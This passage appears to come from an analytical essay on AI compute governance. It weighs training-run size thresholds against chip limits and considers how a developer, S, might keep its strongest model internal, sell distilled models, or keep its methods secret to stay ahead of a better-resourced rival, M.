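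Rules that apply only to training runs above a certain size are easier to escape than limits on a company's total stock of chips. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some highly capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that small training runs undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's description covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

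The effect on S of a limit on the size of training runs depends on who else has its efficient methods. If only S has them, the limit hurts M more, because M was relying on larger runs. A limit on chips hurts whichever company can't get them, however good its methods are.

### Keeping the best model internal

S could also protect its lead by using its best model only for its own research. M then couldn't train on the model's answers and would have less chance to study how the model approaches problems. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could do this, or sell their most powerful models only to selected customers.

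Keeping the model private loses S revenue that it needs to buy chips. Suppose that selling the model lets M cut S's lead by a fifth in each generation, as in the fourth column of the table, but also earns S enough to double its compute. M's lead in copies would fall from 10:1 to 5:1 and its lead in experiments from 5:1 to 2.5:1, so its advantage would shrink from 4.5 to about 2.6. In the first generation, S's lead in quality would then grow from 6 to about 8 despite the copying. If S could not buy more chips, the revenue would help its research much less, and secrecy would be the better choice. Export controls therefore give the developers they restrict an extra reason to keep their strongest models private.

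S could compromise by selling a smaller distilled model and keeping the larger one for research. M could still learn from the smaller model, but not as much as from the larger one. S would earn less than if it sold its best model, although many customers don't need that model.

Secrecy about methods also helps a developer stay ahead. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's training compute had a competitive downside, even though competitors could learn from the figure only that efficient methods exist. A competitor that knows a result is possible can search for it with more confidence, and M has five times as many chips to use in the search.
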